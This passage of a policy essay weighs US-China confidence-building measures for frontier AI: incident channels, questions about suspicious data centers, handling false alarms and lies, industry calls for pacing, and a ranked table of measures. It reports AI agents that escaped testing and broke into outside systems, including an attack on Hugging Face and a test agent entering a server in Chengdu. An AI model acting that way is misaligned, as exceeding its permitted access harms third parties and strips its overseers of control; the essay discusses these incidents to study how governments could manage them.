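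The first message could be very short, for example: "At 14:10 UTC today a test agent run by an American company entered a server at this address in Chengdu. The company cut it off at 14:25. We do not yet know whether it copied or changed files. An engineer is available now. We will write again by 20:00." The Chinese office could check the address and times against its own records within minutes. The message could also include a statement that no government agency was involved, but this would be weak evidence, because an agency that was involved would write the same thing.

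A message about an AI incident should leave out the model's design, any flaw the model exploited that remains unrepaired elsewhere, and any guess about the cause. Early guesses are often wrong, and correcting one later looks suspicious.

Companies will hesitate to report incidents quickly if their reports become the main evidence against them. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and companies can reasonably expect other officials to agree. American aviation has a partial solution in a confidential system that usually lets pilots avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though it does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty when a lab reports an incident promptly and increase it when the lab reports late, but it should not excuse the lab for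 isolating its tests poorly.

Both offices should also practice with regular test messages, like the hourly passages of Shakespeare and Chekhov sent over the Washington–Moscow hotline. Every few months, they should hold an unannounced drill in which a real company sends a fictional report. The time the report takes to reach an officer in the other capital would be the most useful single measure of whether the channel works.

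### Asking about a suspicious program

Even a perfect system for reporting accidents would not cover the case that matters most for a crash program. Suppose American analysts find a large new data center in western China that is not in any public plan. Nothing has gone wrong there, so China has no incident to report. The channel, as Bessent described it, gives the Americans no agreed way to ask about the site, so they will keep guessing. Chinese analysts who notice that an American lab has stopped publishing have the same problem.

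The older agreements show how to fill this gap. In 1971 the superpowers allowed requests for information about unexplained nuclear incidents, and in 2013 the United States and Russia allowed questions about cyber incidents. The Vienna Document gives a state 48 hours to answer a question about unusual military activity. An AI channel could use the same deadline for questions about a particular site, a training run or a sudden change in a lab's behavior.

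A useful answer would contain details the other side can check. A government could say "It is a commercial data center" even if that were false. The operator's name, the site's power supply, its opening date and a recent photograph of the cooling equipment are much harder to invent, especially if analysts can compare them with later satellite images.

In the running example, an unexplained cluster raised the estimated chance of a crash program to 31%. Suppose the analyst asks about the cluster and believes, again using invented figures, that an innocent government would give a checkable answer 80% of the time and a government with a crash program would give one 20% of the time, as cover. A checkable answer would lower the chance to 10%, and a refusal would raise it to 64%. If innocent governments answered only 40% of the time, because they had other secrets to protect, a checkable answer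 would lower the chance to 18% and a refusal would raise it only to 37%. Questions therefore work best when both governments have agreed in advance on a few facts they will always provide.

Questions also reveal what the person asking knows. If Washington asks about a building that Beijing thought was well hidden, Beijing learns something about American satellites or spies. Governments will probably keep their most sensitive suspicions to themselves and ask mainly about things that appear in commercial satellite images, which still include most of the data centers likely to cause alarm.

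China would worry that the United States would ask many questions in order to map its AI industry. A limit of perhaps 12 questions a year for each side would discourage this and force analysts to choose the cases that concerned them most. The rules could also let a government confirm a site's approximate size and say that it is military, but decline to describe the work there. Such an answer would not reassure a very suspicious rival, but it would be better than silence and much better than a lie that is discovered a year later.

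Beijing may reject all questions as disguised accusations. If so, the two governments could begin with voluntary explanations. Either could send a short message before doing something likely to alarm the other, such as opening an unusually large cluster. Johnson did much the same when he explained the flight toward the Liberty before Kosygin asked about it.

### False alarms, lies and silence

A broad trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose American labs see 200 suspicious events in a year, of which ten are real intrusions into Chinese systems. A sensitive rule that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 190 would send 28 messages, about a third of them correct. A strict rule that catches seven and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send about 11, nearly two thirds of them correct. The strict rule is better for deciding when to wake a minister, but the sensitive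 rule is better for ordinary notices, because an unreported intrusion looks like concealment and a duty officer can tolerate some false alarms.

Corrections need as much preparation as warnings. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. An AI duty office should have a cancellation message ready in English and Chinese, and the recipient should confirm that everyone who received the alarm has received the cancellation.

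A government could abuse the channel by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident, or by inventing a dangerous escape to see how the other side's defenders respond. It could also ask for the victim's logs, supposedly to help, and use them to learn how the victim detected the agent. The victim should therefore choose what to share, and the sender should have to provide its own technical details first.

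Outsiders may also try to use the channel. AI can now imitate a person's voice so well that a call that sounds like a familiar official is weak evidence that the official is calling. This is another reason to use written messages, as the 1963 hotline did. Each message should carry a digital signature, and in an emergency the recipient should confirm it over a second line before acting.

A government that lies over a lasting hotline can lose the other side's trust. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter sent Leonid Brezhnev a protest over the direct link. Brezhnev replied in writing that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin. Carter could compare this statement with the facts, and he said publicly that it was false and that the episode had drastically changed his opinion of the Soviet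 Union.

The most likely failure is that Beijing would refuse to answer, as it has with American calls before. An automatic receipt would at least show that the message had arrived. The agreement could also let the duty officer send a standard reply, such as "We have received your message and are examining it", without asking permission. If no reply came, the sender should repeat the message through the embassy and the ordinary emergency response teams, and publish nothing for an agreed period so that the other side could respond without losing face.

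Officials should be careful about how they interpret a rival's silence. The rival may be planning something, may have been the victim of an intrusion it does not yet understand, or may just be waiting for a decision from the top, as Chinese officials probably were in 2001. An American analyst who knew how often the Chinese office had responded late during drills would have a much better idea of which explanation was likely.

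## What Washington, Beijing and the AI companies would have to accept

Washington, Beijing and the AI companies would each like to know more about their rivals than they are willing to reveal about themselves. An incident channel would require little of them, since a government uses it only after something has gone wrong. Giving notice of training runs, listing data centers and allowing visits would require much more. President Trump opposes anything that might slow American AI, and Chinese officials suspect Washington of using safety talks to hold China back. The leading American labs say they want a way to slow down together, but none has slowed down for long on its own.

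### Washington's lead and the November chip rule

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Four days later, after his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he would rather not combine the two countries' AI efforts. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In Shenzhen in November he conceded that AI had some bad elements but said he would not allow robust regulation, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

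These statements don't rule out confidence-building measures. Trump rejected limits on development and a merger of the two countries' work, and notifying the other country of a training run involves neither. His reasoning is still a problem, because a government that thinks it is far ahead has a motive to conceal what it is doing.

Estimates of how far ahead the United States is differ. Trump says "by a lot". Shortly before the May summit, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, put the lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close Chinese models had come, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Chinese openness would therefore be useful to Washington, at least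 as a check on its own estimate.

Some former officials defend the talks on these grounds. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and what has failed there. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her warning that without dialogue the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That warning would give a Chinese official who read it a good reason to say less at the next meeting.

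On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around its export controls by renting American chips abroad. Data centers now need a license for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

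*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) also reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Washington will therefore learn how much computing Chinese developers rent abroad, which is part of what a CBM would have asked Beijing to disclose voluntarily. But Beijing gets nothing in return, and Chinese companies have a new reason to rent through intermediaries. If Washington later proposed that both governments report their overseas computing, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it was looking for contracts to cancel.

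The United States would have to give up some secrecy too. A notification scheme would have to cover its military and intelligence agencies, which no current reporting law covers. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release and created a classified test for dangerous cyber abilities, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Because the test's threshold is secret, officials would find it easier to tell Beijing how large a training run was than to say that a model had crossed the threshold.

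### Beijing's two conditions

Beijing has stated its conditions mostly through semi-official channels. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) treated a 30 August post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, as terms for the September talks. The two sides would have to jointly distinguish genuine security threats from "mere technological competition", and the United States would have to show that its own companies obeyed the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

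The demand to separate threats from competition could work for or against CBMs. A Chinese negotiator could say that a commercial training run is competition and therefore none of Washington's business. But an American analyst looking at an unexplained data center cannot tell whether it is a threat or competition, and a notice is meant to help with that. If Beijing wants Washington to stop treating ordinary Chinese AI work as a threat, it has some interest in showing which work is ordinary.

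The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already mostly meets the demand for equal rules. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The federal government has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and its review framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American companies face the tighter rules. This is a good answer in substance, but Yuyuantantian asked for published rules and the framework is secret, so Beijing cannot confirm that the United States is treating its own companies strictly.

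Chinese scholars have explained more fully what reciprocity might mean. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that the two countries exchange incident reports, model evaluation methods and experience with red-teaming. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports her warning that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. She wanted to limit the talks to a few serious dangers so that AI security would not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and work out its details.

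Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, would start with emergency contact points between agencies. She asks governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, advice that Washington ignored in November. She also acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has left Americans to shape much of it.

If both governments had to list their data centers, China would disclose more new information than the United States, because American companies already publish so much about theirs. Beijing might reasonably ask for a different kind of information in return. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials worry that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos against their country. Details of who has access to Mythos could be a fair exchange, because each government would then give the other information it lacks.

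An accident may also be Beijing's greatest fear. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders see a rushed American lab as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI, which could threaten the Communist Party's rule. This is an inference, but in a July speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

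### The companies and the pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The signatories argued that AI might soon automate much of AI research and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. The Decoder pointed out that they asked for the ability to slow development and did not call for a pause.

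OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had gone further in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that it wanted checks to stop anyone from using a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

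Pacing would limit what developers do, so it is arms control rather than a confidence-building measure. But a notification scheme would need some of the same tools the letter asks for, such as agreed ways of counting training compute. The letter also suggests that some of the most important American companies would file notices even if these might lead to limits, as long as their rivals had to file them too.

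Signing is easy, however, and the companies' conduct is less clear. After their models broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The companies can reply, as Chinese developers could, that a lab that stops alone only gives the lead to a less careful one.

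Antitrust law gives the companies another reason to wait for their governments. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn an agreement to restrict output without considering its purpose. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that a joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output. The Supreme Court once rejected safety as a defense for engineers who had banned competitive bidding. A lab that pauses alone runs little legal risk, a formal pact carries the most, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments and checks that would make a pause effective would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

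Notices avoid most of this difficulty because a law would require each company to report to its own government, and Felstead notes that obeying a statute is plainly not a conspiracy.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models. Since 2024, government nuclear experts have also tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret facility. The companies would object mainly to Washington passing any information on to Beijing, where a competitor might see it. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude, so it is unlikely to trust a promise of confidentiality. A short notice with no technical content would limit the damage if Chinese officials shared it.

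The companies also face liability for what they report, as OpenAI's dealings with state investigators show. In return, they would get some protection from sabotage, since a frightened rival government would target the data centers they own.

OpenAI made a more sensitive disclosure in September, when it said that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Fortune (2026) reported that people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants regulators to make every lab publish its progress toward self-improving AI.

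OpenAI voluntarily gave this figure, which resembles the hardest notice to obtain, a report on automated AI research. But OpenAI chose its own definition, and a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to choose a flattering one. A workday of an agent's effort may also be worth much less than a person's. A Chinese analyst might therefore learn more from changes in the figure than from its size.

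### Five views of what the talks are for

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and engineers to exchange best practices for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. Their best evidence is the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation of foreign policy officials raised trade and political complaints. If neither side can win concessions, both have less reason to send people whose job is to seek them. But an analyst worried about a particular building in western China would learn nothing about it from a discussion of red-teaming.

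Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "parallel" discussions and actions. Neither government would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. This arrangement is hard to break, because each side does only what it already thinks wise. In 2024, for example, neither Biden nor Xi needed the other's permission to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. For the same reason, parallel action probably won't lead either side to share much sensitive information. A president who sent Beijing a list of secret sites and got nothing back would have trouble defending the decision to Congress.

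Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft. A duty officer could use agreed red lines to judge which incidents are serious. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that such a mechanism was too much to hope for in the next phase. By late September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, but they have not agreed on any red lines.

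Red lines can fail if they depend on intentions. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. A rule against AI agents entering hospitals or power grids would be easier to apply because it concerns what happened. Xiao similarly proposes a list of protected infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities.

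McGuire wants a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure". He expects limits on China only later, though MacCarthy and Schonander make it sound as if he wants the talks themselves to produce them. He argues that China will not accept or obey limits while it believes it can catch up. He thinks tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, which would frighten Beijing into negotiating seriously. China would then have little leverage, so most of the constraints would fall on it, with modest ones on the United States.

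A wide and growing American lead could do great harm before it produced any agreement, because that is when Beijing would be most afraid of a crash program and most tempted to hide its own work or sabotage its rival's. Some of McGuire's own evidence also gives reason to doubt that a lead would produce an agreement. He notes that Chinese military strategists partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions in arms control, and people who believe that are unlikely to make concessions when they are weak. Kimmel adds that China appears to be building toward nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

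The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to talk openly about pacing AI development. Research on controlling AI needs time, and asking whether China is interested commits nobody to anything. It would also test Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't. But pacing needs far better verification than a notice does, and opponents could use pacing to discredit the smaller measures. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market R Street Institute, already warns that dialogue can turn into binding constraints that hurt whichever side honors them.

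Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people who took part in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate 12 possible topics for the dialogue. The former officials thought only two topics were more likely than not to lead to productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and mostly drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, so the ratings are weak evidence, but the former officials know how such talks usually go.

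When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. These are sensible places to begin, but most of them concern dangers from third parties, and two governments could cooperate fully against terrorists while still suspecting each other of a crash program. The dialogue also needs a separate item on each other's large projects. On that item, the two sides would have to bargain a little, trading one kind of information for another while leaving chips out of the deal.

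### Political differences from the Cold War

Private ownership makes confidence-building measures harder but doesn't rule them out, because governments can compel companies to file reports, and American and Chinese laws already require some. A harder problem is that the people who understand frontier models rarely have authority over them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority. Any exchange of notices would need stable offices on both sides.

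The lack of accepted parity between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle to limits on AI than to confidence-building measures. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles when the two countries set up the hotline in 1963, and they did not limit those missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China may refuse to freeze its position in second place, but it would not have to do so to join an incident channel.

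**If the first mover might gain a lasting advantage**, a confidence-building measure can lose its basis. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. By that loose metric, an eight-month lead makes the leader's models four times as capable as the follower's, and the ratio stays at four while both sides improve at the same speed. But if the leader's AI systems sped up its research so that its models doubled in capability every two months, they would double six times in a year while the follower's doubled three times, and the ratio would rise to 32.

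A government that expected this would have no good reason to give notice of its automated research or its most important training runs, even if its rival promised to do the same. It would still want an incident channel, because a frightened rival is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and a government that expects to win has the most to lose from a war before then.

Faster technical change is mostly a difference of degree from the Cold War. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build a system of talks and small agreements, or three to six doublings at McGuire's rate. Compute thresholds would go out of date in that time, but a telephone number or a promise to answer questions would not.

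McGuire also stresses that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. By his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive before the crisis and signed two agreements within nine months after it. This slightly overstates the case, because both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear tests there. The Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of smaller scares. Governments can therefore reach agreements without a shared crisis, although having one speeds up the process.

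The attack on Hugging Face may be a partial substitute for the Cuban Missile Crisis. Xiao writes that a Chinese open-source model from the company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. Still, neither Washington nor Beijing feared for its survival that week, as Washington and Moscow had in October 1962.

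### The measures ranked by feasibility

The measures below are ranked from easiest to hardest to accept, based on a judgment of what Washington, Beijing and the companies might agree to in the next few years. The ranking does not reflect how valuable each measure would be.

| Measure | Consent needed | Secrets exposed | Information gained | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Incident channel** | Low: both governments have agreed to one | Few | Moderate, and only after an accident | Useful to both sides however large the lead |
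| **2. Rules for stray test agents** | Low: labs can begin alone | Some, through logs and signs of what the agents can do | Good, if the warning comes before a complaint | Needs no treaty, though spies will ignore it |
| **3. List of large data centers, with shared images** | Moderate: governments and site owners | Few for known sites, many for hidden ones | Good on capacity, none on use | Satellites can already see most of these sites |
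| **4. Contacts between AI labs** | Moderate: lawyers and travel officials | Some, depending on the agenda | Good on safety methods, weak on secret programs | Cheap, but one spying scandal could end it |
| **5. Questions about suspicious sites** | Moderate: each side must agree to answer | What the questioner already knows | High, if the other side can check the answer | Deals with the real worry, but may sound like an accusation |
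| **6. Advance notice of large training runs** | High: new laws covering companies and the military | Timing, size and rough location | High, if nearly everyone files | The country that is ahead may refuse |
| **7. Escorted visits** | High: owners, tenants and both governments | Layout, security and chip suppliers | Moderate, for one site on one day | China will fear tighter export controls |
| **8. Sealed logs and attestation** | Very high | Timing of experiments, possibly the model | High in principle | Nobody has shown that it works against a hostile state |
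| **9. Notice of automated AI research** | Very high | How fast the leader is improving | Very high, but hard to check | A leader expecting a lasting advantage has no reason to agree |

The measures near the top of the list reveal the least about a crash program, so an analyst who fears one would much rather have the sixth measure than the first. But the duty offices that handle accidents could later handle notices too, and a government that had answered a few questions without harm might be more willing to answer others.

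Which measures are easiest to accept could change quickly. If AI did not speed up AI research for several quarters, leaders might stop expecting a permanent advantage, and advance notice would become easier to accept. If a new export rule targeted sites on a declared list, the list would become one of the harder measures to accept.

### Steps one state can take alone

Washington could publish its review framework for frontier models, leaving out the classified test. The framework apparently treats American companies more strictly than Chinese open-weight models, but the United States gets no credit for that in Beijing while the framework stays secret. The published framework would be credible because outsiders could check whether the government delayed a release when the rules required it. Putting the framework into law would help more, since a new president can cancel an executive order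 in a day.

Either government could publish a list of its largest data centers without waiting for the other. A false entry would be risky because the rival could check it by satellite. To limit the risk of getting nothing in return, the government could say it would update the list after a year only if the other side had published one. This is close to Sheehan's parallel action but puts some pressure on the rival to respond.

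China has an advantage in publishing test results because American researchers can download most Chinese models and repeat the tests, which makes honest results much easier to believe. Beijing could also hold its own labs to the audits it demands of American ones and publish the findings. Proposing an agenda for the dialogue would require even less of Beijing.

Companies could keep reporting figures like OpenAI's on automated research, using the same definition every quarter and letting an outside auditor see the records. A company that published embarrassing figures would be more believable afterwards. Publishing research on alignment and control, as the Center for American Progress recommends, might make Chinese models safer too, but Beijing would learn almost nothing from it about whether the United States was running a crash program.

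A more demanding step would be to invite the other side to tour a huge new site and ask for nothing in return. A government using that site for a crash program would be reluctant to make the offer, but it might if the secret work were somewhere else. Letting the visitors choose one site from a list of ten would be more convincing.

The most urgent opportunity is to keep the incident channel open if the trade talks it grew out of break down. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Either government could announce now that it will answer the channel at any hour even if the truce lapses. China's promise would have little credibility at first, because it has cut off military contacts in past disputes. It would become more credible if a Chinese officer answered a test message during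 the next round of tariffs.
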